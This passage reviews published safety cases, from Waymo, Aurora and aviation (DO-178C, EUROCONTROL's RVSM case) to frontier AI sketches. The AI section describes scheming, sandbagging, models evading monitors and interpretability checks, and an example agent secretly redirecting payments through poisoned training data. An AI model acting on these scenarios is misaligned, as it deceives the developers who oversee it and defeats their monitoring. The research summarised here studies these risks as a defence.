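Waymo's collision-avoidance tests begin with a mistake or surprising move by another road user. Engineers simulate the Waymo vehicle's response and compare it with that of NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober human driver who is watching the danger develop. They group the scenarios and score each group on whether a collision happens and how badly it would injure people. The vehicle has to do at least about as well as the model.

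Aurora's test on 29 crashes is easy to understand, but it is fairly weak because it replaces the driver who caused each crash. Many fatal crashes involve a tired, drunk or distracted driver, and an ordinary attentive driver might also have prevented many of the 29. Aurora doesn't compare its system with such a driver. Waymo's benchmark is explicit and more demanding, but Waymo scores scenarios in groups, so good results in some can offset worse results in others. Its tests also leave out conflicts that the Waymo vehicle starts. Waymo uses other criteria for those, including a comparison of predicted collision rates with those of human drivers.

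Aurora and Waymo also treat stopping differently. In Aurora's "fail-safe" branch, a truck with a serious fault reaches safety by pulling over, preferably at a chosen place off the highway. Waymo has a separate criterion, "impeded progress", for the harm that a stopped or slow vehicle can do, even when stopping was the right response to a fault. This criterion sets limits for stops near fast roads, delays to other traffic and the resulting collisions.

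### Audits and crash records

In November 2025, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read the company's policies, interviewed staff, and found that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The audit covered how Waymo writes, manages and assesses its safety case. The result makes it more likely that the company follows its published method, but it is not an independent finding that the cars are safe.

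Waymo's crash record is much stronger evidence on that point. By the end of March 2026, its vehicles had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) reports that they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The company uses these figures to check the predictions it made before deployment. The figures cannot replace those predictions, because they cover past software in cities where the fleet already operates, and each new release needs approval before anyone has crash data for it.

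*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that causing less harm overall than human drivers is not enough to make a vehicle acceptably safe. For instance, a fleet could reduce total injuries while shifting risk onto a particular group or driving negligently in some situations. A safety case can include claims about these problems, which a single crash rate can hide.

### A framework made for reuse

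Uber and Aurora invited others to learn from their frameworks but tailored them to their own businesses. Michael Wagner and Carmen Carlan designed the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework (2024) for any developer of automated vehicles. It combines argument templates with guidance on building a safety case under UL 4600, and each company has to supply its own system details and evidence.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) proposes a three-stage review in which assessors trace a company's argument to cases that experts have already examined, such as Open Autonomy, and judge the quality of the evidence. The comparison should help an assessor notice a missing branch of the argument. It will not reveal a hazard that those cases also omit, so the assessor still has to look for new hazards.

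### The BSI example for a traffic-sign detector

Company frameworks give little guidance on how to argue that a single machine-learning component is safe. In January 2025, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published an example by Richard Hawkins, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. It applies ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, to a neural network that finds traffic signs in camera images. Hawkins also led the work on AMLAS, the method used in SMIRK's safety case.

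Hawkins follows one hazard, a missed or imaginary stop sign, through the development process:

1. Engineers decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. They turn this into requirements for the detector. It must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement limits false detections.
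3. They translate these into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a measure that combines missed, false and badly placed detections. The detector must reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.
4. They set requirements for the data, then collect about 52,000 images from German roads and add artificial bad weather.
5. They train many models and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false detections.
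6. People who did not develop the model create a separate set of test images. The chosen model keeps its score above 0.90 until the artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

The argument for the detector consists of five fragments, one from each stage. The example is useful because it connects a danger on the road to a number that a machine-learning engineer can test.

Hawkins acknowledges several omissions. He assumes that somebody else has dealt with hardware faults and with errors in the computer that runs the model. He does not address every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, and he shows only one pass through a process that engineers would normally repeat many times. The specification also requires tests of the detector inside the complete vehicle, but the example ends with tests of the detector alone.

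Other gaps affect the argument itself. Hawkins does not give the permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so a reader cannot check whether 95% of frames is strict enough. He says engineers must justify the score of 0.90 against the original safety requirements and outlines how, but does not include the calculation. The requirement covers heavy fog, but he does not say how heavy a fog the haze level of 0.5 represents. He does suggest that a developer might respond to such a result by restricting the vehicle to lighter fog.

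The data also fall short of a requirement for an equal number of images of every sign in the British traffic-sign regulations. The German images contain 43 classes of sign, far fewer than the regulations define. The example describes removing the signs that Britain does not use, but this cannot supply the missing British signs. The gap may not affect stop signs, which look almost the same in both countries, but it is a defeater for the claim that the data meet their requirements. The example is best read as a detailed sketch, since it comes without the kind of model, images and test logs that let readers examine SMIRK.

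### What the law requires

Vehicle law increasingly requires companies to make a safety argument to an authority, but not to publish it.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires companies to get government authorisation before their vehicles may drive themselves. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The Act leaves the contents of an application to regulations and does not require companies to publish a safety case. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

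UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025). Under the UN rules, the manufacturer must give the approval authority documents that explain the system and why it is safe. The manufacturer can keep the most sensitive analysis on its own premises if inspectors can read it there. This material is something close to a safety case, but the public does not see it. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, under which authorities would assess a document explicitly called a safety case.

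The United States has relied more on voluntary disclosure. NHTSA encourages developers to publish a safety self-assessment that covers twelve topics, and Aurora's 2025 report is the fourth edition of its self-assessment. In 2021 Waymo proposed that federal regulation begin with companies certifying their own safety cases.

States can ask for more. California's motor-vehicle department approves the conditions in which a driverless fleet may operate, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. When Waymo expanded its approved area to include San Diego and Sacramento, it had to ask the commission to approve an updated Passenger Safety Plan. Waymo (2026) made the request in a public filing, but the plan covers much less than the company's safety case.

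## Published safety arguments in aviation

The safety argument for civil airborne software is usually not written down, unlike the arguments for automated vehicles, which the approving authorities read but the public does not see. Aircraft makers get approval by meeting the objectives in the DO-178C guidelines, which leave the reasoning unstated. According to Holloway's *Explicate '78* (2015), compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, was the main route to approval for about two decades. Civil safety cases, unlike the military one for the Nimrod, appear mostly where no ready-made standard fits, for example when controllers change the spacing of air traffic or a research agency wants to fly an unmanned aircraft.

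### The argument missing from DO-178C

In 2012 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, and NASA agreed that NASA researchers would write out the argument implied by the DO-178C guidelines. Holloway and Graydon (2018) present the result in *Explicate ’78*. They kept to the wording of the guidelines, guessed as little as possible, and finished the argument before judging any of it.

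DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have. A fault in Level A software could cause a catastrophe, but one in Level D software could cause only a minor failure. Level E software has no objectives to meet.

At every level above E, engineers start from system requirements, which describe what a piece of aircraft equipment must do. Suppose that a system must warn the pilot when the aircraft is about to land with its wheels up. Software engineers turn this into high-level requirements, such as the height below which the warning sounds, and then write the code. One branch of the Level D argument runs from the top claim down to the evidence as follows:

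- Top claim: the software does its intended job and is as safe as Level D requires.
  - Strategy: argue that the software is correct. This relies on an assumption that a separate safety process has checked the system requirements.
    - Claim 1: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements.
      - Claim 1.1: they comply with the system requirements.
      - Claim 1.2: they are accurate and consistent.
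      - Claim 1.3: engineers can trace them to the system requirements.
    - Claim 2: the finished code satisfies the high-level requirements.

The evidence for claims 1.1 to 1.3 is a single document, the software verification results. Claim 2 has its own branch of five claims, on matters such as robustness and compatibility with the aircraft's computer. A parallel "confidence argument" covers the development process, including planning, version control and quality assurance.

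The weak point in this branch is the step from claims 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 to claim 1. DO-178C and its supporting documents do not explain why those three properties are enough, so Holloway and Graydon could only state that they are sufficient for Level D. Level C adds three more properties, including that the requirements can be verified, and the guidelines do not explain this difference either. Claim 1.2 is also a problem because DO-178C never defines an "accurate" requirement, so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that engineers agree on a definition elsewhere.

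Rushby was more willing to guess at the reasons. He reads the same part of DO-178C as mainly meant to show that the high-level requirements leave nothing out and add nothing unnecessary. He treats some of the other objectives as ways to increase confidence, since reviewers are more likely to have checked requirements properly if, for instance, those requirements are verifiable. This is plausible, but Holloway and Graydon had good reason not to follow him, because the committee that wrote DO-178C had itself tried to agree on a full rationale. Its members mostly accepted that the objectives were necessary, but disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each should apply to. Holloway and Graydon suspect that the missing reasons help explain why different assessors demand different things from applicants.

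Writing out the argument also showed how much it depends on work outside DO-178C. The top claim is about safety, but the claims beneath it are about correctness, and they support it only if the system requirements already include everything needed for safety. If the requirements set the wheels-up warning to sound too late, a team can follow DO-178C perfectly and still produce software that warns the pilot too late. Rushby notes that investigators have traced some serious incidents to faulty requirements. Holloway and Graydon think some critics of DO-178C have overlooked its reliance on a separate safety process. They also ask whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

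FAA specialists reviewed several versions of the argument, and nobody at two public presentations seriously doubted that it matched the guidelines. It is less clear whether the guidelines are adequate. Holloway and Graydon judge the upper levels of the argument generally adequate, but could not assess the lower ones without the records of an actual project. They did not try to quantify the argument's strength, and Rushby (2017) reports that they had found implausible results from all 12 of the numerical methods they examined. In the terms used for published cases, *Explicate ’78* is closest to a template, because it names the documents an applicant must supply but describes no particular aircraft. Holloway and Graydon suggest a case for a realistic software product as a possible next project.

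### EUROCONTROL's case for closer vertical spacing

Until 2002, aircraft flying above about 29,000 feet in Europe had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters in the 1960s were too inaccurate at that height for a smaller gap. On 24 January 2002, the 41 participating states reduced the minimum to 1,000 feet for approved aircraft between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet. The change, called Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM), created six new cruising levels. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, wrote a safety case before the change. Kelly, a journalist at *Flight International*, reported that EUROCONTROL considered failure to finish the safety case in time one of three major risks to the programme.

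EUROCONTROL's RVSM safety case is mostly prose, with nine pages of Goal Structuring Notation in an appendix. Fowler (2008), in *The Generic Safety Argument*, uses it to train safety engineers and calls it "still one of the best examples" in air traffic management. He rearranged the argument to fit a general template, so his version shows the reasoning but not EUROCONTROL's original layout. The top claim is that RVSM is acceptably safe, meaning that the risk of an accident is within a numerical target, no higher than before the change, and as low as reasonably practicable. The first two conditions are separate because the risk could rise and still be within the target.

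Four claims support the top-level claim: that the specification is safe, that the states will implement it correctly, that the switchover will be safe, and that EUROCONTROL will continue to demonstrate safety in service. The claim about the specification has the most detailed support.

| Claim about the specification | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The concept is intrinsically safe | Modern altimeters and autopilots are accurate enough, measurements of aircraft in flight confirm this, and a collision-risk model meets the target when nothing fails |
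| The design is complete | Safety requirements cover airspace, equipment, flight planning, and procedures for crews and controllers |
| The system works in normal conditions | RVSM had operated over the North Atlantic for about four years, and a five-year programme of simulations covered 11 areas of Europe |
| The system can cope with abnormal events | Procedures cover emergencies, radio failure and loss of the equipment RVSM needs, and engineers assessed the effects of turbulence |
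| Internal failures are under control | Analysts studied equipment faults and errors by planners, crews and controllers, then set limits on how often each hazard may occur |

The first three rows address whether the system would be safe if everything worked. Fowler argues that this question is necessary because air traffic control exists to reduce an existing risk. A control system could be perfectly reliable and still be unsafe if its rules put aircraft too close together, and a case that covered only failures would not show this.

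EUROCONTROL itself collected the height measurements for the case. Aviation Today (2002) describes ground stations that used a central site and four receivers in a square around it to work out an aircraft's true position from its radar transponder signals. The stations then calculated the error in the aircraft's altimeter from its reported height and weather data. Stations at Nattenheim in Germany and at Geneva began operating in November 2000.

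### How the numbers held up

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, set the numerical targets. They limit the risk of a mid-air collision due to lost vertical separation to 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Technical errors in keeping height, such as altimeter faults, may account for at most 2.5 of these.

Izquierdo (2004), in *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*, a EUROCONTROL draft, checked whether RVSM still met the targets two years after it began. The collision-risk model multiplies two quantities:

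1. How often one aircraft passes directly over another when they should be 1,000 feet apart. This is too rare to count reliably, so analysts count passes within half a nautical mile and use the size of an average aircraft to estimate how many were direct. For level flight, the answer was 0.00809 per flight hour.
2. The probability that an error has put both aircraft at the same height. For technical errors, this was 3.62 in a billion.

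The product is about 0.03 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, roughly 85 times lower than the technical target. This estimate is strong evidence that the equipment was good enough, because it is based on a large number of measurements. Aircraft in 100 of the 107 monitored categories met the height-keeping requirements.

The evidence on human error was much weaker. It came from states' reports of aircraft that had left their assigned height, for example because a pilot misunderstood a clearance. In four months the states sent 51 reports, of which 29 were usable. Nine described deviations of 1,000 feet or more, though none involved a second aircraft. Including human error raised the estimate to between 0.8 and 2.0 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. The range reflects uncertainty about regions that had reported no deviations.

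Both figures are below the target of 5, but the upper one was more than three times the estimate for 2003. Izquierdo believed that states were reporting too few deviations. The reporting rate had fallen to about a quarter of its level before the change. If states had reported fewer than about two in five deviations, and the unreported ones were similar, the upper estimate would exceed the target. Izquierdo concluded that the data could not show with enough confidence either that RVSM met the overall target or that it had not increased the risk of collision. The draft still called RVSM "tolerably safe", subject to these limitations.

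### Reuse of the European case

Lapie, Beaulieu and colleagues (2008) drew on the European case in *AFI RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, written when 52 states and territories in Africa and the Indian Ocean planned the same change. Their full case is public. Its four main arguments concern the safety requirements, the concept, how each state implements it, and the switchover. The team identified 28 hazards in normal operation and 20 during the switchover, and judged all but one tolerable if the states took the proposed precautions. The exception was an aircraft deviating from its clearance where controllers had no surveillance, which the team called extremely difficult to mitigate.

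The summary nevertheless describes the identified hazards as "sufficiently mitigated" and concludes that RVSM can be considered tolerably safe. At the time, analysts were still updating the collision risk estimate, and states had agreed to significantly reduce the rate of vertical incidents. Readers can find these defeaters because the document is public. In a doctoral thesis, Chowdhury used part of the case to test a method for evaluating assurance cases.

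EUROCONTROL has also published arguments meant for reuse. Its *Safety Argument for Precision RNAV in Terminal Airspace* argues that the specification of a method for navigating precisely near airports is safe. Local authorities have to add their own arguments about implementation, transition and operation.

### Searching published cases for fallacies

Fowler's praise for the European case contrasts with the findings of Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They looked for public safety arguments in any industry and found eight. They chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow: the RVSM case, a preliminary case for managing EUROCONTROL's airspace as a whole, and a case for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation. Two of the researchers read each case separately, noted any reasoning that seemed faulty,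 and then met to agree on which notes described real fallacies.

| Case | What the reviewers read | Faults | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVSM | Nine pages of diagrams | 29 | Reasons that do not support the claim (16) |
| Whole European airspace | Two pages of diagrams | 14 | Ambiguous or misleading language (6) |
| Swiss waste repository | 22 pages of bulleted text | 2 | Missing evidence (2) |

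One claim in the RVSM case is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of flight-crew training is valid. Four statements are offered as support, but only one is relevant. The other three say that the programme has specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training would work. A template could easily spread this kind of fault, because a diagram with something beneath every box looks complete.

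One argument in the whole-airspace case was that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. It did not cover the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. In the waste case, experts had chosen which uncertainties to analyse, but the case did not list the rejected suggestions or give the reasons for rejecting them.

The count of 29 makes the RVSM case look worse than it was. Fifteen of the 16 irrelevant reasons were the same inference repeated, and counting it once would reduce the total to 15. The reviewers read only the diagrams, so the prose may have answered some of their objections. They assessed the form of the arguments and did not claim that any of the systems was unsafe.

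The two reviewers often noticed different things. Only four of the 29 faults in the RVSM case were flagged by both reviewers, partly because one of them stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. Each found two examples of unclear language, but not the same two. This supports Rushby's advice to use several reviewers with different points of view. The study had only two reviewers and three hand-picked cases, so it cannot show how common fallacies are in safety cases generally. It does show that a published and admired case can contain basic errors that careful outsiders can find.

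Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers from their own findings and five general lists. They planned controlled trials to test whether the list helped reviewers. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues later worked on detecting such fallacies by computer (*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, 2016), because manual review is expensive and depends on scarce expertise.

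### NASA's unmanned aircraft

NASA has written safety cases for unmanned aircraft on real missions, including Earth-science flights. Existing standards did not cover many of these operations, so NASA had to base its arguments on the particular aircraft, airspace and precautions. Denney's *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* lists approval of unmanned flights among the FAA's uses for assurance cases.

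These operations rely on several layers of protection against an accident. According to *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach*, the safety case has to show that each layer works, that the layers work together, and that no subsystem makes another less safe. These requirements address the fault Greenwell's reviewers found in the whole-airspace case, which covered the parts separately and left out their interactions.

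The aviation regulator and NASA's own safety boards reviewed and approved some of the safety cases, and the aircraft then flew. This was a stronger test than SMIRK's pedestrian detector faced, since nobody had to decide whether to allow SMIRK on a road. However, each approval applied to a particular operation, so it is little evidence of whether the same argument would suit another aircraft or place.

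### Machine learning in the air

Machine learning is difficult to fit into DO-178C because engineers cannot trace a neural network's individual weights to requirements. The problem is smallest at Level D, where the guidelines do not ask for detailed low-level requirements. Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues used this in 2021 to argue that a low-criticality machine-learning system could meet the Level D objectives. In 2023 they extended the work to Level C with a system that recognises airport signs, using two neural networks of different designs so that one could detect the other's errors. Their work demonstrates how an applicant might argue for Level C, but it is not a regulator's approval.

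Research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has concentrated on mathematical proof. The original system looks up its advice in a very large table, which neural networks can replace with a much smaller program. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, a method they used to check whether such networks always behave as intended in specified situations. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that keeps part of the original table as a fallback. A proof about a network's behavior can be excellent evidence for one claim, but it does not show that the claim is the right one or that the aircraft's sensors supply correct data. The ACAS Xu studies therefore support parts of a safety argument but do not establish a DO-178C level for the whole system.

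In two reports from 2020 and 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean developed a process for assuring neural networks that adds steps for managing data and checking training. In a 2023 report, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied mathematical verification to a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. The reports propose methods and include trials on examples, but do not certify a product or assign it an assurance level.

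EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 it opened a public consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap favours starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, because a safety argument for the second kind would have to cover behaviour that nobody has yet tested.

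## Safety case sketches and templates for frontier AI

EUROCONTROL and NASA wrote safety cases because an airspace change or a flight needed approval. In frontier AI, researchers began publishing templates and sketches in March 2024, before any developer had written a full safety case for a frontier model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, was Anthropic's first safety argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

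### Four types of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the possible arguments into four types. They explained them by asking why a robber might not steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is an infant. The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the robber is in jail. The model might be dangerous if unrestricted, but monitoring, isolation or other measures stop it.
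- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal. The model could cause serious harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: the head of the security service says the diamond is secure. A credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. They also rated specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. No argument got top marks on all three. Tests of dangerous capabilities, the usual basis for inability arguments, were usable early and could give strong confidence, but scored "weak" for powerful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Inability arguments, the easiest to make, are therefore the first to stop working.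 Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the models of late 2025 could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

The paper also contains a tree in Goal Structuring Notation for a whole hypothetical deployment, including millions of copies of a model, the software around them and the people who oversee them. The tree contains no data about any real model. Developers would first list the unacceptable outcomes and justify their assumptions about the setting. They would then divide the deployment into small subsystems, assess each one alone, and assess what the subsystems could do together. The last step covers the kind of interaction missing from EUROCONTROL's case for the whole European airspace.

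### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presented one inability argument in much more detail. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They focused on cyberattacks because experts understood the risk relatively well, and chose an inability argument because developers were already relying on such arguments, often without stating them.

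The top claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. Goemans and colleagues treat it as one branch of a larger case that would also cover weapons and loss of control. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, then follow a single conventional example down to the test results:

1. Risk model: a risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a person with no cybersecurity expertise wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI system must not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
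2. Proxy tasks: testing a model on real infrastructure would be dangerous, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises. The solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, which makes scoring automatic. One set of exercises tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them.
3. Thresholds: experiments or expert estimates establish how well non-experts and apprentices score without the AI system.
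4. Evaluation: the developer tests the system in several ways, for example as an independent agent, as an agent with hints from a person, and as an assistant to human participants. The scores have to stay below the apprentice's level.
5. Elicitation: the developer shows that low scores reflect low ability, and not poor prompting, missing tools or deliberate underperformance by the model, known as sandbagging.

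The template uses Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. It pairs each argument with a "side-claim" about what must be true for the argument to work, which makes the weak points easy to find.

| Step | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From conventional attacks to a few risk models | The list includes the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security |
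| From a risk model to proxy tasks | A system that fails the exercises would fail to help with the real attack | Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the system does badly, and separate scores may miss what skills achieve in combination |
| From human scores to thresholds | Participants perform like real attackers | Participants have different motives and practical constraints |
| From test scores to inability | The testers brought out the system's full ability | Others may keep better techniques private, a hostile state may have better training data, or the model may sandbag |

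Much of the argument depends on the first step. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot enable basic attacks is unlikely to enable advanced ones. This is reasonable for people, who usually learn simple skills first, but less certain for AI models, which might fail a beginner's exercise with many steps and still spot an obscure flaw in a large program. The example also measures only skill. A criminal who stays at the same skill level but uses the system to launch a thousand times as many attacks would not cross the threshold. Goemans and colleagues list this gap among their open questions.

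Their main defence against sandbagging is to train the model further on examples of the task done well and then test it again. This training should make it hard for a model to keep hiding an ability. The method can fail if the examples show a worse approach than the one the model would have used. For instance, a model trained on exact mathematical solutions to physics problems may stop using simulations, even if it did better with them.

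Novel attacks need a different argument, because nobody can write tests for an attack unlike any known one. Goemans and colleagues support theirs with evidence of monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. This part of the template relies on the developer noticing a new danger and responding in time, so it is not really an inability argument. The team notes that harm could outpace the response and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, but leaves the answers to these two defeaters to a future full case.

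The template contains no results for any model. Its risk modelling draws on published research and advice from UK AISI, and suitable exercises were available in collections such as Cybench, but a developer would have to supply everything else.

### A sketch about scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider a model that might work against its developers. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The sketch, led by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, breaks the risk into three probabilities:

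P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

A developer can argue that any of the three probabilities is low. It might argue that the model is unable to scheme, that the model is unable to do serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would prevent such harm. Balesni and colleagues accept alignment arguments, which concern the middle probability, only as extra support because they consider the science too young. They use the formula to organise the reasoning and warn that actual estimates would very likely be inaccurate.

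In the worked example, a company uses an AI agent to produce training data from invoices. The agent could secretly replace some payment addresses with its own, so that a model trained on the data would later misdirect money. The first two arguments fail because the agent does well on most tests of openly visible scheming and succeeds about half the time when testers tell it to carry out the attack. The company then adds automated monitors and human reviewers. After three rounds of attack and improvement, the monitors miss 1% of attacks and the reviewers miss 0.5% of those flagged. Half of the undetected attacks fail because of the agent's mistakes, which leaves a success rate of about 0.75%.

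All these figures are invented, and Balesni and colleagues say their outline omits the evidence a real case would need. One monitor examines the agent's internal activity, and nobody had validated such a monitor in the way the example describes.

The 0.75% is the risk from one attempt, but the claim covers a year of use. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0075)^100, or about 53%. Clymer and colleagues explain that this formula can mislead because developers respond to the attempts they catch. In the example, the company shuts the agent down after the first detection, so the chance that an attack succeeds before then stays close to 0.75%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the company keeping its promise to shut the agent down.

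In the supporting alignment argument, the company puts the agent in 1,000 tempting but fake situations, and the agent behaves well in 99.9% of them. It presumably misbehaves in the remaining one, which the argument doesn't explain. A real safety case would have to explain that failure, because the test is meant to catch a misaligned agent before deployment.

### Anthropic's three sketches

Roger Grosse of Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* in 2024. ASL-4 is one of the risk levels in Anthropic's safety policy, and the sketches concern the danger of sabotage by models with sophisticated strategic abilities. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), another on control measures, and the third on an analysis of the model's incentives. Grosse warned that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds", as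 quoted in the forum discussion *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*.

Grosse wrote parts of the sketches as if Anthropic had already done the work, describing evidence that a future case might contain. In one passage, "we" have tested the whole method by asking a team to produce a misaligned model that escapes detection. Elsewhere, Grosse notes in brackets that one claim still needs justification, namely that a model could not work out how to manipulate its own internal activity to avoid detection. One commenter proposed testing this with a pattern of activity that researchers had found inside Anthropic's Claude, which represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could ask the model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating that pattern as little as possible.

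The interpretability sketch relies on finding internal features that correspond to things like an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features activate more than a handful of times in use, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find these features, since automated methods for interpreting a feature need examples of it activating. The features that matter most would almost never activate in harmless use. This is a serious defeater because an unidentified feature cannot trigger the withdrawal.

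### Misuse safeguards and debate

An inability argument doesn't work for a model that already has a dangerous ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that safeguards keep the added risk of a large-scale harm below a threshold. The evidence would come from capability tests, testers' attempts to get around the safeguards, and expert judgement about threats.

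The harm in the example is hypothetical. The example also assumes that the developer would need one month to notice a growing risk and respond, a figure described as "an arbitrary stand-in". Whether the argument works could depend on the real figure. If attackers could share a way around the safeguards and cause the harm within a week, the developer would respond too late, even if the test results were the same.

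The most ambitious sketch, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, concerns trustworthiness. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) start from a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which has the better case. They combine theory and experimental evidence with results that researchers still need to obtain. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before relying on it. But writing the sketch helped them identify research questions that became the basis for the alignment part of UK AISI's research agenda.

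Buhl, Pfau and colleagues label some steps "deductive" even though the lower claims do not strictly imply the upper one, because they could reword the claims to make the implication strict. Rushby's standard would require this rewording, which is important because it forces an author to state any missing premise.

### How the sketches build on each other

Later writers borrowed both the argument types and the notation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) briefly sketches an inability argument for a widely released model that stays below a set of capability limits. Balesni and colleagues took their notation from Goemans and colleagues, and the misuse example cites both papers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses inability and control arguments for misuse. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies inability, control and trustworthiness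 arguments to AI systems that might manipulate people.

The last of these also explains why control arguments may stop holding over time. These arguments depend on human testers being able to find attacks at least as good as the model's own. For manipulation, that assumption becomes hard to defend once the model is as capable as human experts.

A shared vocabulary makes the sketches easier to compare, but it does not strengthen the claims they have in common. For example, the papers led by Clymer, Goemans and Balesni all use further training to reveal a model's hidden abilities, and all warn that it may fail. The researchers' agreement on this method adds no evidence that it works.

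### A general framework and a government example

In January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Ottawa proposed a more general set of building blocks for safety cases. Their paper, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, notes that earlier templates cover only some kinds of claims, arguments and evidence. Organisations also use the same words differently, it notes, so one team's "robustness claim" may mean something else to another.

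Their framework classifies the three parts of a safety case:

| Part | Types |
|---|---|
| Claims | Assertions about the system, constraints on it, and claims about its capabilities |
| Arguments | Demonstration, comparison, causal explanation, risk, and norms or values |
| Evidence | Tests, studies of internal mechanisms, comparisons, expert judgement, formal methods, models, and data from use |

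The types can overlap. Lee and colleagues use "template" for the structure of a whole case and "pattern" for a smaller, reusable piece of reasoning. Their four patterns address difficulties that are common in AI:

- Developers discover what a system can do only after training it.
- Evaluators often have no correct answer with which to compare the output.
- The system keeps changing after release.
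- Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is below an acceptable threshold.

Lee and colleagues apply the framework to a real-world AI tool that evaluates bids for government contracts. The setting suits the framework because officials have no answer key showing which bid should win. In such cases, developers often argue that the AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that the older system, whether human or automated, often never had formal certification either. A comparison alone may therefore show only that the new system is as bad as the old one.

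The user may also have little control over the underlying model. If an outside company updates it, the safety case may no longer describe the system in use. Lee and colleagues want developers to update the case continuously from test and monitoring results. They also propose software for building and checking cases, and a registry for storing approved ones.

The tender example takes the framework beyond invented deployments, but it provides little evidence about the dangers in the other sketches. A bad contract decision can be unfair or expensive, whereas Clymer and colleagues are concerned with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A case that tender decisions are fair would also be closer to a general assurance case than to a safety case.

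### The critique from safety engineering

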